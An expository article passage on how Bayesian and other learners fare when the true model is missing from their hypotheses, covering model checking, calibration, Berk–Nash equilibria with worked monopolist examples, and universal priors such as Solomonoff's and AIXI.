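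The bettor can test independence without assuming a particular bias by playing a separate game against each possible bias and counting only her lowest stake, a method that *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) describes. The last column of the table shows this lowest stake, which passes 100 at the twelfth toss. In *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, Saha and Ramdas (2023) instead have the bettor take the tosses two at a time and bet only when the two differ. Heads-tails and tails-heads are equally probable under any fixed bias, so even odds on the order are fair. A bettor who expects the alternating coin to switch nine times in ten increases her stake by 80 per cent on each pair after the first, and it passes 100 at the eighteenth toss. For measurements, *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) uses ranks to reduce the hypothesis that order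 does not matter to a single distribution.

Smaller errors take longer to detect. Polson and colleagues show that the average time to reach c is roughly log c divided by the KL divergence per observation. If a coin with no overall bias switches between heads and tails on 60 per cent of tosses, a bettor who knows this rate needs about 230 tosses on average to multiply her stake by 100 against somebody who assumes independence.

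A bettor who does not know what kind of error to expect can spread the stake. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) applies this idea to physical models with unknown quantities that researchers infer from measurements. It divides the stake among several strategies, or experts, each of which tests for a different pattern in the fitted model's errors. If one expert's pattern matches the real one, that expert's share grows without limit and eventually pushes the total past any threshold. Spreading the stake causes a fairly short delay. If the switching strategy had received only a twentieth of the stake, the total would have reached 100 by the fifteenth toss instead of the tenth. But somebody has to think of the patterns, and a bettor whose experts all tested for a change in the coin's bias might never have noticed the alternation.

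### Can a Bayesian doubt her own forecasts?

An observer can use any of these tests on the agent. It is less clear that the agent can use them on herself and remain a Bayesian. The British statistician Philip Dawid studied forecasters who learn the result of each forecast before they make the next. A forecaster is *well calibrated* if, for example, it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which she gave rain a probability of 30 per cent. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, lets anyone select a test set of days by any rule that uses only information available beforehand. If the set is infinite and the forecaster is coherent, then by her own probabilities she is certain that

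(frequency of rain in the test set) − (average forecast in the test set) → 0

This is because, given what she knows each day, she expects her next error to be zero on average. A version of the law of large numbers then implies that the errors cancel out, however cleverly someone chooses the days.

The agent with the alternating coin is well calibrated overall, since her forecasts approach 50 per cent and half of the tosses are heads. Dawid uses her model as an example and suggests selecting only the tosses that follow a head. On the 50 such tosses among the hundred, she gave heads an average probability of 52 per cent, and all 50 landed tails. If the coin alternates forever, her forecasts for these tosses will stay miscalibrated, an outcome to which she gave probability zero.

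Dawid concluded that she also cannot recalibrate her forecasts without being incoherent. If she finds that it rains on only 20 per cent of the days for which she says 30, she cannot coherently start saying 20, because her 30 per cent was supposed to take account of everything she knew, including her past record. Dawid found this hard to accept, because it means that a coherent forecaster breaks the spirit of Cromwell's rule about her own competence. He recommended that forecasters treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would a computer's, and modify or replace them when they fail, even though the change would be incoherent.

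Dawid doubted that any coherent prior could correct its own calibration, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. Dawid also warned that an incoherent repair is not guaranteed to improve the forecasts. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, showed that some non-Bayesian updating can do better than Bayes' rule when the model is wrong, which makes incoherence look less like a defect in itself.

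In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not Dawid's conclusion. No finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a statement about an infinite one. And a forecaster with a complete prior has already decided how she would respond to every possible history, so he saw no reason for her to change her mind when one occurs. Kadane added that nobody could construct such a prior, because it would have to anticipate every future discovery and how persuasive it would be. His argument works for an ideal agent, but a real forecaster knows that she did not anticipate everything, which supports Dawid's advice. *The calibration question* (1984) raises a different objection, that long-run frequencies have no bearing on whether the probability of any particular event is a good one.

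The philosopher Gordon Belot turned Dawid's worry into a general charge of arrogance. In his main example, an agent sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether it will eventually repeat the same block forever. Any finite beginning is compatible with both answers. If she is open-minded, meaning that no finite evidence settles the matter for her permanently, one can construct a sequence on which she fails by showing her repeating digits until she thinks repetition more likely than not, then irregular ones until she thinks it less likely, and so on without end. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, proves that such failures are "typical" in a topological sense, yet she must give them a total probability of zero. He objects that Bayesian theory does not allow her to admit that she might fail. He does not blame her for the failure itself, since every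 method fails on this problem for some sequences.

Belot's sense of "typical" comes from a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence. A set of sequences is negligible if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it. If the digits record whether it snows, the second player can make it snow exactly when the forecaster thinks it unlikely, for long enough to ruin her calibration. So for every Bayesian forecaster, the set of sequences on which she is well calibrated is negligible.

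This measure of size is open to question. By the same standard, a typical sequence of heads and tails has no long-run frequency, because the second player can always add enough heads, and later enough tails, to keep the proportion of heads from settling. We should not expect that of a fair coin, so Belot's result does not show that an agent will probably fail. But his point about modesty requires only that some failures are serious possibilities and that the agent has to be certain they won't happen.

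Some Bayesians avoid the conclusion by giving up *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without it, the theorems no longer require the agent to be certain that she will reach the truth. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, grants that Belot has a good argument against agents with precise probabilities, but holds that it does not extend straightforwardly to those with imprecise ones. Both replies allow an agent to say that she may be wrong, but neither would help her notice that the coin alternates.

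### Refutation without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi accept that model checking is not Bayesian and see no harm in that. They compare the Bayesian agent to an employee whose interests may differ from the employer's. The agent is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, while the statistician who employs it knows that all of them are probably false. The statistician supervises the agent by checking the model. Box took a similar view earlier, in *Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982), where he wrote that Bayesian methods completely solve the problem of estimation, but that the most essential part of model criticism needs a justification in terms of frequencies.

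Gelman and his colleagues modelled how income affects voting in the American states. Their first model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. When they let the effect vary, they found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. Gelman and Shalizi also point out that physicists knew Newtonian physics had problems before anybody had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

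Lindley took the opposing view, that you should reject a model only in favour of a better one. Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who wrote in 1995 that pure significance tests have "no role to play in the Bayesian framework". On this view, if the model contains every distribution you are willing to entertain, rejecting it means rejecting probability models altogether. If you are willing to entertain others, you should add them and calculate their posterior probabilities.

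The alternating coin offers some support for this. Somebody who counts switches already suspects that the coin may switch too often or too seldom. We can write this suspicion as a model. If we multiply the probability a fair coin gives each sequence by 3 for every switch in the sequence, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, we get a coin that switches three times in four. Ranking sequences by their number of switches is the same as ranking them by how strongly they favour this rival over the fair coin.

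But the person who counts switches does not have to give the rival a prior, or decide whether the rate is three in four or nine in ten. A graph can also reveal a pattern that nobody had in mind. When Gelman and the political scientist Gary King studied the redrawing of electoral districts, they assumed that it shifted the advantage between parties by a constant amount. They then saw from a plot that its main effect was to reduce bias towards either party, and added this to the model. Schervish's advice applies once somebody has seen the pattern, so it could not have led them to look for it. On either view, the number of switches, the straw model and the bettor's strategy all come from outside the model under test.

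### Missed errors and false alarms

No test can find an error that leaves the probabilities of the observations unchanged. Belot gives the example of someone who tries to learn from a series of tosses whether a coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The same problem can matter for a decision. Suppose a fifth of a restaurant's dishes test positive for *Salmonella*. Either the test strips are perfect and a fifth of the dishes are infected, or a tenth are infected and the strips also turn positive on one clean dish in nine. Both models predict that 20 per cent of dishes will test positive, so one that is badly wrong about the kitchen will pass every check on those results. To tell the models apart, the inspector would have to collect a different kind of data, for example by using the strips on food she knows is clean. Gelman and Shalizi say that no model is safe from criticism even if it passes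 all possible checks, and they doubt that putting a prior on a quantity the data cannot determine solves the problem.

A check may also raise a false alarm. Someone who runs 20 independent checks on a correct model, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. False alarms are more likely still if they choose the checks after seeing the data. Laskey notes that for any data set one can afterwards write down a model that would have predicted it exactly. Her bound covers only rival models chosen in advance, so it does not apply to a model written this way.

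With enough data, a test may correctly reject a model over an error that doesn't matter. If a coin switches between heads and tails 51 per cent of the time, a million tosses will contain about 10,000 more switches than independence predicts, or 20 standard deviations. The assumption of independence is certainly false, but it is still good enough for predicting the number of heads. Gelman and Shalizi assume that their models are false, so they look for errors that would undermine the conclusions they care about.

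A failed test also does not show which model should replace the old one. After 99 switches, the agent should give up independence, but the data fit a coin that almost always switches, a person who turns it over by hand, and a machine that will start a different pattern on the next toss. Gelman and Shalizi usually expand the old model into a larger one that includes it as a special case. Here the agent could let the probability of heads depend on the previous toss, as Lindley's scientist did, and would then have to check the larger model too.

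Fuchs (2026), in *Model Specification and Efficient Truth Convergence*, proposes a more systematic search. The space of all possible distributions is too large to work with, so he scatters a few precise hypotheses across it, knowing that they are probably all false. He collects data until one of them reaches a posterior probability of, say, 95 per cent, and then builds a finer model in that region. He is deliberately using the posterior's tendency to settle on the least bad hypothesis, which Berk's theorem describes. The search covers only distributions over the variables the researcher has decided to measure. Fuchs lists hidden variables and changes over time among the reasons its results may not hold up.

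## When the agent's own actions hide the error

Predictive checks and bets against a model can use only the data available, and an agent's actions partly determine what data it sees. A shop that always charges one price learns only how much it sells at that price. If its model is right about that price and wrong about the others, the sales record will pass every check, and the shop, following its model, will keep charging the same price. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) review economists' work on agents that learn within an incorrect model from data that depend on their own actions.

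### An equilibrium between belief and action

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such an agent can end up. Her model is a list of hypotheses, and each hypothesis θ gives a probability distribution of results, Qθ(a), for every action a. Suppose she settles into a pattern in which she takes action a for a share σ(a) of the time. The pattern is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if it leads back to itself:

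1. The pattern determines the data. Each action produces results from its true distribution, Q*(a), and she sees these results in the proportions σ(a).
2. The data select hypotheses. By Berk's theorem, her belief concentrates on those with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the actions she takes: K(θ) = Σ σ(a) × D(Q*(a)‖Qθ(a)).
3. The selected hypotheses justify the pattern. Some belief over them makes every action in the pattern optimal.

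An action she never takes has no weight in K, so the data place no limit on how wrong she can be about it. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. At least one such equilibrium exists when there are finitely many actions and results, although it may require her to mix several actions.

One of their examples is a monopolist who does not know the demand for her product. In a variant with invented beliefs, she can settle on a wrong price. On average she sells 42 − 4 × price units a week, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and production costs nothing. Her best price is 5.25, at which she would sell 21 units and take in 110.25. However, she is certain that raising the price by 1 loses only 2 sales, and she uses her sales figures to estimate the intercept, A. She then expects a revenue of price × (A − 2 × price), which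 is highest at a price of A/4.

Suppose she starts at 5.25 and holds each price long enough for the new sales to outweigh all the earlier ones:

| Price | Average sales | Intercept she infers | Price she charges next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 21 | 31.5 | 7.88 |
| 7.88 | 10.5 | 26.3 | 6.56 |
| 6.56 | 15.8 | 28.9 | 7.22 |
| 7.22 | 13.1 | 27.6 | 6.89 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 7 | 14 | 28 | 7 |

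At a price of 7 she forecasts average sales of 28 − 2 × 7 = 14, and she sells 14. She takes in 98 a week when she could take in 110.25, but nothing she sees at this price will suggest it. Economists call this special case, in which the agent's beliefs exactly match the data from her own actions, a *self-confirming equilibrium*.

The earlier rows do contain evidence that she is wrong. With an intercept of 28, she should have sold 17.5 units a week at a price of 5.25, but she sold 21. Because every hypothesis on her list has the same slope, updating by Bayes' rule can only change her estimate of the intercept. If she had been confident from the start that the intercept was 28, she would have charged 7 from the first week, and there would be no earlier rows.

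### Prices that never settle

Other mistakes about demand prevent the monopolist from settling at all. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, showed that a monopolist with a misspecified model can change her price back and forth forever. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2020), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, apply the beliefs of Nyarko's monopolist to the demand curve above. She can charge only 2 or 10, and she is sure that the intercept lies between 28 and 32 and the slope between 1.5 and 2.5. The true values, 42 and 4, are outside both ranges. Each price then produces data that recommend the other:

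| Price charged so far | Average sales | Best-fitting demand on her list | Revenue she expects at 2 | Revenue she expects at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 32 − 1.5 × price | 58 | 170 |
| 10 | 2 | 28 − 2.5 × price | 46 | 30 |

Even in such cases, we can predict how often the agent takes each action. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that her next action depends mainly on how often she has taken each action before. Here, if she has set the price at 2 less than a quarter of the time, her best-fitting curve predicts more revenue at 2, and if she has done so more often, it predicts more at 10. The share of the time she charges 2 therefore stays close to a quarter, which is the only Berk–Nash equilibrium. At that point her best-fitting curve is 30 − 2.5 × price, and she expects a revenue of 50 from either price.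 She actually takes in 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one, which averages 32 given how often she charges each.

This monopolist's overall average of 10 sales a week is exactly what her belief predicts, but at a price of 2 she sells 34 units where she expects 25, and at 10 she sells 2 where she expects 5. Any check of her sales data that separated the two prices would expose the error within weeks. Such a check would not help the monopolist who settled at 7, because her forecasts for that price are correct.

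### Keeping a rival model in reserve

An agent might do better with a second model to turn to. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) studies an agent with two models, each with its own prior over its parameters. She acts on one model at a time. After each result she calculates the *Bayes factor*, the rival model's marginal likelihood divided by the current model's, and switches if it exceeds a threshold α > 1. To switch back, she needs equally strong evidence in the other direction. Ortoleva's agent gives up a prior when something improbable happens, whereas Ba's agent keeps a model that predicts badly if the rival predicts just as badly. Ba's agent has no prior over the two models themselves. Citing Savage, Ba argues that people can't be expected to attach probabilities to every model of the world.

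Ba's example is an artist who chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. His average sales are (effort + talent) × demand, and his cost is effort × (effort + 0.5). His true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so his best effort is 1. He is certain about his talent but has to estimate demand from his sales.

If the artist is overconfident and thinks his talent is 2, his sales disappoint him and he blames the market. He ends up making no effort and believing that demand is 1, so he expects sales of (0 + 2) × 1 = 2 and gets (0 + 1) × 2 = 2. If he is underconfident and thinks his talent is 0, an effort of 1 brings sales of 4, so he infers a demand of 4 and raises his effort to 2. That brings sales of 6, so he infers a demand of 3 and lowers his effort. No single value of demand fits both results. If the correct model is available as an alternative, the underconfident artist is certain to abandon his own model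 eventually, however high the threshold. The overconfident artist may never do so, because both models predict the same sales at zero effort.

Ba proves that this holds in general. A model can persist against every rival, including the true one, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that is *p-absorbing*. This means that an agent who used only this model would, with positive probability, eventually take only the actions in that equilibrium. Because the agent might switch models before she reaches the equilibrium, her prior must give the parameter values that support it a total probability of more than 1/α, where α is the switching threshold. Changing α changes this requirement but not which models have a p-absorbing equilibrium.

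The value 1/α is easy to derive when the agent takes only equilibrium actions from the start. Suppose her model gives prior probability m to a parameter value that correctly predicts the results of those actions. Her model's marginal likelihood is then at least m times the probability of the data under the true model, so the ratio of the true model's likelihood to hers can never exceed 1/m. If m is above 1/α, that ratio is too small to make her switch. A false rival would have to predict the data better than the true model by chance, which Ville's inequality makes unlikely. With a threshold α of 20, which statisticians often treat as strong evidence, a prior probability just above 5 per cent is enough.

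The monopolist with the wrong slope shows why the early data matter. If she charges 5.25 for one week and then settles at 7, the data from that first week will typically be about 450 times as probable under the true demand curve as under hers. If she were comparing her curve with the true one and her threshold for this ratio were 20, she would switch. If she always charges 7, the two curves make identical forecasts, so she has no reason to switch.

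*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba 2021), an earlier version of the paper, applies the same reasoning to investors. Those who are extremely pessimistic about the stock market stay out of it and see no evidence that would correct them, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn how the market behaves. The later version adds that a simple false model with a concentrated prior can be more durable than a correct one. An agent whose correct model spreads its prior over many parameter values may abandon it after an unlucky run of data and then be stuck with the false one.

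### Models that compete by their results

In Ba's account, a model persists if it fits the data. Fudenberg and Lanzani instead let models spread when they lead to actions with higher payoffs, either because successful agents have more offspring or because others imitate them. Each generation learns from the previous generation's data, and occasionally a few "mutants" consider a larger set of hypotheses. Fudenberg and Lanzani ask whether the old behaviour then returns.

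A self-confirming equilibrium resists every such mutation. The old model already fits the available data perfectly, so mutants with a larger model have no reason to act differently. The monopolist therefore stays at 7 here too, even though it could do better.

When the old model fits imperfectly, the mutants find a better explanation but may earn less by acting on it. In one example, people choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5 and pay a tax that rises steeply above a certain income. They believe everyone pays the same rate on all income, so they work too hard, choosing 5. Mutants who allow the rate to rise with income learn from people whose incomes are close to the point where it jumps. They take this steep rise to be typical of the whole schedule and cut their effort to 3. On average, after tax and the cost of effort, choosing 4 would leave a person with about 2.8, while 5 leaves 2.6 and 3 leaves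 2.5, so the cruder model survives.

The outcome can also depend on small differences in the data. In another version of the problem, the monopolist thinks the intercept is between 33 and 40 and the slope between 3 and 10/3. In equilibrium she may charge the better price, 2, anywhere from 87.5 to about 97.2 per cent of the time. If the share is below 97 per cent, mutants who allow slightly more extreme values conclude that demand is steeper, charge 2 and prosper. If it is above 97 per cent, they conclude that demand is higher overall, charge 10 and die out. The wrong model therefore resists these mutants only when it reduces her profits least. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies competition of this kind in games and finds that a false model can do badly while few people hold it but well once it is common, because its adherents then learn from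 different data.

### Explanations that fit equally well

Every demand curve that predicts sales of 14 at a price of 7 fits the monopolist's data. If her list contained many of these curves, Berk's theorem would not determine which of them she comes to believe. Jin (2026) shows in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* that, in models with a continuum of parameter values, belief concentrates on the best-fitting values with the smallest *local learning coefficient*. Each best-fitting value has neighbors that fit almost as well, and the coefficient measures how quickly their total prior probability shrinks as the required fit becomes closer.

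Jin's example is a worker with a disappointing career. The worker's model has two unknowns between 0 and 1, her ability q and her circumstances c. It predicts averages of q(c − d) and q(q − c) for two measures of success, where d is a known constant. Both averages turn out to be zero. She could have no ability, in which case c can take any value, or her ability and circumstances could both equal d, so that bad circumstances cancel out her talent.

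Both explanations fit perfectly, but the parameter values close to the first form a strip along the line q = 0, while those close to the second form a small disc around a point. If she demands a fit 100 times closer, the strip becomes 10 times narrower and loses 90 per cent of its area, while the disc loses 99 per cent. The learning coefficients are 1/2 for the strip and 1 for the disc, so the odds in favour of "no ability" grow roughly with the square root of the number of observations. She will eventually blame herself almost entirely, whatever smooth prior she started with, even though no observation counted against the other explanation.

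Jin defines a *singular equilibrium* as an action that is optimal under a belief selected in this way, and proves that long-run behaviour can settle only on such an action. If there is none, the agent cycles. She can cycle even when her model includes the truth, but only for a set of true parameter values to which her prior gave probability zero. When an agent's actions hide the error, her beliefs about untried actions may therefore depend on how her hypotheses are arranged around the data.

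### Trying something else

The monopolist who charges 7 could find her mistake by charging 6 for a while. But according to her model, she would then take in 96 instead of 98 and learn nothing, since she regards the slope as known and already knows the intercept. Being more patient would not change her mind, because she would calculate the value of learning with the same model and get zero. Ba's agent doesn't experiment to compare her models either, because she chooses each action as though she would never switch models. Ba considers this reasonable when the environment is complex and switches are rare, and compares the agent to a scientist who works with Newtonian mechanics and finds it hard enough to run experiments within that theory.

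Some learning methods experiment automatically. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from her posterior in each period and acts as if it were true. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out what this does for an agent with two actions and two models, both of which may be false. If the models recommend different actions, there are three possibilities:

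- **Self-confirming.** Each model fits better on data from the action it recommends. The agent settles on one of them, and chance decides which.
- **Uniform dominance.** One model fits better whichever action she takes, and she settles on that one.
- **Self-defeating.** Each model fits worse on data from the action it recommends. Her beliefs never settle, but the share of time she spends at each level of confidence approaches a fixed distribution.

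The two best-fitting curves in the table for Nyarko's monopolist are a self-defeating pair. If she considered only those two and used Thompson sampling, she would charge the worse price about 30 per cent of the time forever. In the self-confirming case, her random draws become rarer as she grows more confident, and they may stop while she is still wrong. Dai and colleagues show that in both cases the total loss can grow in proportion to time, even though Thompson sampling explores without a separate rule for doing so. She draws only from the hypotheses on her list, so she tries only actions that would be best if one of them were true.

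It might help if the agent worried that her whole list was wrong. Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* describes an agent whose worry fades when a model explains her observations well, so her behaviour can cycle. The monopolist's worry would fade at 7, where her error is hidden. Formenti's master's thesis, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), considers players in a game who see only part of what their opponents do and treat all their models as approximations. They can still settle on beliefs that their own play never contradicts. Better feedback reduces the number of such outcomes, but a stronger aversion to uncertainty has no consistent effect. Formenti compares treating models as approximations to Savage's distinction between small worlds and the grand world.

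To escape, the monopolist has to put some value on information that is worthless under her present model, as an introspectively unaware agent does. If she changes her price by d, her model forecasts a loss of 2d² a week. Her sales forecast will be wrong by 2d units, which adds an average of (2d)²/2 = 2d² a week to the log odds of the true demand curve against her own. By her model's forecast, each unit of log odds therefore costs her one unit of revenue, however large the price change. Odds of 100 to 1 would cost her log 100, or about 4.6 units, whether she charges 6 for two or three weeks or 6.5 for about nine weeks.

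That is cheap, since the right price would earn her an extra 12.25 a week. If she thought there was only a 1 per cent chance of such a gain, the trial would pay for itself provided she could use the result for about 38 weeks. But she can't do this calculation beforehand, because both the gain and the speed of the test depend on the true demand curve. The real cost also depends on which way she moves:

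| Price | Sales she forecasts | Actual average sales | Revenue she forecasts | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 18 | 96 | 108 |
| 7 | 14 | 14 | 98 | 98 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 96 | 80 |

Her model treats 6 and 8 as equally good places to experiment. At 6 she would earn 10 more a week than she does now, and at 8 she would lose 18. An agent with a correct model also pays for trials, and gains less from them. *The ignorant monopolist redux* points out that a monopolist who experiments too much gives up valuable early profits. Fudenberg and Lanzani expect forced experiments to be rare, so that false beliefs about untried actions would disappear much more slowly than beliefs that conflict with everyday data.

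Experiments also do not help an agent who does not compare the results with her forecasts. Esponda and Pouzo stress that a misspecified agent's beliefs can remain wrong even if she never stops experimenting. Nyarko's monopolist keeps trying both of her prices, but each time she only moves to another false demand curve on her list. She would need a predictive check or a better rival model to learn more from the sales data she already has.

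## Priors and decision rules designed for a truth outside the list

The monopolist might have avoided her mistake without having to detect it. She could have used a prior that covered so many demand curves that the true one was bound to be among them, or chosen her price knowing that every curve she considered might be wrong. Researchers have developed general versions of both ideas.

### A prior over every computer program

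Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a prior that covers every process a computer can simulate. Picture a general-purpose computer running a program whose bits come from coin tosses. A particular program of 20 bits turns up with probability 2⁻²⁰, so short programs are far more likely than long ones. The program may use further tosses as a source of randomness, so it can represent a biased coin as well as a fixed sequence. The probability that the computer prints a given sequence is Solomonoff's *universal prior* for that sequence. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write it as a mixture:

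ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

Here x is a sequence of observations, ν(x) is the probability of x under the process ν, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. The sum runs over all the processes, each with a positive weight.

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. For every process h in the mixture, therefore,

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ h(x) + K(h)

The left side is the total loss of the mixture's forecasts. A forecast loses 1 bit if it gave the actual result a probability of a half, 2 bits if it gave it a quarter, and so on. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the sequence of doubling blocks, which Laplace's rule of succession never learns to predict. The program gives the sequence probability 1, so the mixture loses at most 100 bits in total, however long the sequence runs. The mixture therefore gives a probability of a half or less to at most 100 of the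 digits that occur.

The mixture is guaranteed to do almost as well as any computable forecaster. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that this guarantee does not depend on where the data come from. The forecasts are guaranteed to approach the true probabilities only if the true process μ is itself in the mixture. In that case, the total error is at most proportional to log(1/w), where w is the prior weight of μ.

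Suppose an adversary can read the mixture's forecasts and always produces the digit to which the mixture gives the lower probability. The mixture then loses at least 1 bit on every digit. The bound still holds, because no computable forecaster can do much better on this sequence. But if a program could print the sequence, the bound would limit the mixture's total loss, and that loss grows without limit. The adversary is therefore not computable, so the mixture does not include it.

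The same argument shows that the mixture isn't computable either. If a program could calculate the mixture's forecasts, a slightly longer program could serve as the adversary. A real computer can approximate the mixture by running more and more programs for longer, but whenever it stops, it has left some programs out, so an actual agent is still using a small world.

### From forecasts to actions

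The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action with an agent he called AIXI. Its mixture covers all computable environments that respond to actions with observations and rewards. AIXI chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward under this mixture and revises the plan after each observation.

Good forecasts do not guarantee good actions. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the rewards of actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't, and the bias of its prior never goes away. AIXI has the monopolist's problem with a much longer list of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents with *dogmatic beliefs*, which expect any departure from their current policy to end in catastrophe. Like the tribe that never skips its prayer, such an agent never tests its belief, so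 it never finds out that it was wrong, even if the true environment is on its list.

The bias can come from the choice of programming language. A program that is short in one language may be long in another, and this affects every weight in the prior. A different language adds at most a constant to the total loss of forecasts, but its effect on actions can be permanent. One standard measure of intelligence averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that it can score arbitrarily close to the lowest if the two priors differ.

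An agent can escape some of these traps by Thompson sampling. MIRI notes that AIXI with Thompson sampling eventually acts optimally in any environment that a computer with a source of randomness can simulate. But this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Meulemans and colleagues point out that random exploration may incapacitate the agent, and every policy is then optimal because the agent can no longer affect anything.

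### An agent inside its world

AIXI is also not part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to predict, so she is smaller than it is, and a complete model of it would have to include a complete model of her. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis, let alone a prior over many.

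A description of the world can be much shorter than the world, so Emmy could conceivably know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, as MIRI accepts. But she could not work out most of what they imply. Even with the true hypothesis on her list, she would be unable to use it if she couldn't calculate how probable it makes the next observation. Bayes' rule requires that likelihood, and without it she cannot tell whether the observation counts for or against the hypothesis.

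A world that contains the forecaster may also react to the forecasts. MIRI gives the example of mapping an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and then build the road somewhere else. Any definite map will be wrong, so adding more maps to the list does not help.

Other agents cause a similar problem. Suppose two Bayesian players each have a list of strategies the other might follow, and the first player's best strategy is missing from the second player's list. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs and may change her own best strategy, which may then be missing from the first player's list. AIXI has an acute form of this problem. Its list contains only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so a world with a second AIXI is not on the list.

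### Agents that predict their own actions

Two papers from 2025 try to include the agent in its own hypotheses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study *joint AIXI*, which applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole record of actions and observations, as though one program had produced both. They prove that even in a very simple environment, where each observation copies the action just taken, the mixture never learns this rule for some sequences of actions.

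The failure depends on the mixture's probabilities for the next digit adding up to less than 1. Some programs stop printing, so the mixture reserves some probability for the record ending. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets the mixture learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Whether it also learns random environments is an open question. The failure is a worst case, since Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself.

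Meulemans and colleagues go further by making each of their agent's hypotheses a *universe*, which describes both the agent and its surroundings, including other agents. They avoid the circularity of mutual prediction with a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. When a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. They also construct an alternative, a universal predictor that the programs on its own list can consult. With either device, the list includes universes that contain the agent and others like it, and the agents' forecasts of one another converge to the truth.

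This agent treats its own choices as evidence. Two identical programs might play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent can reason that its copy will probably choose as it does, and so cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior always links the agent to its environment in this way, because a universe in which two parts share code has a shorter description.

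Their construction solves part of Emmy's problem, since a hypothesis can now contain the agent that holds it, but the agent is still not computable. The programs on the list have access to an oracle that no computer can fully reproduce, and Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation to lose the guarantee that the truth is on the list. All the agents must also share the same oracle, and nobody yet knows how an agent could safely rewrite its own program. Dogmatic beliefs may even get worse, because an agent that treats its actions as evidence can take having broken a habit as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about an earlier version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, because for a suitable oracle a computer can produce a series of answers that eventually settle on the right ones, although nobody can tell when they have settled.

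Even for a universal agent, somebody has to specify the possible actions, observations and rewards, and choose the computer that determines the weights. If the food inspector observes only test results, even a universal prior cannot separate two explanations that predict the same results.

### Matching the best model on a short list

A learner with a short list can aim for the same kind of relative guarantee. In *Misspecified Universal Learning*, Vituri and Feder (2026) consider a learner whose models form a class Θ, while the true process may be anywhere in a larger class Φ. They define her *regret* as the average log loss of her forecasts minus that of the best model in Θ, and look for the forecasting method that minimizes her worst-case regret.

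Under fairly general conditions, a larger Φ makes the learner's task barely harder. Suppose her models allow a coin any bias from 0.25 to 0.75, and she has to forecast the thousandth toss after seeing the first 999. Vituri and Feder calculate a worst-case regret of about 0.000490 if the true bias is also within that range, and 0.000491 if it can be anything from 0 to 1. When the truth is far from Θ, even the best model in Θ forecasts badly, so the learner can easily do about as well. Her task is difficult only when the truth is in Θ or just outside it.

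For the same reason, a learner can have low regret and still forecast poorly. If the true bias is 0.95, the best model on her list is 0.75, and its KL divergence from the truth is about 0.144. Her expected loss from the limits of her list is therefore nearly 300 times the worst-case regret, which is the most she can expect to lose by failing to find the list's best member.

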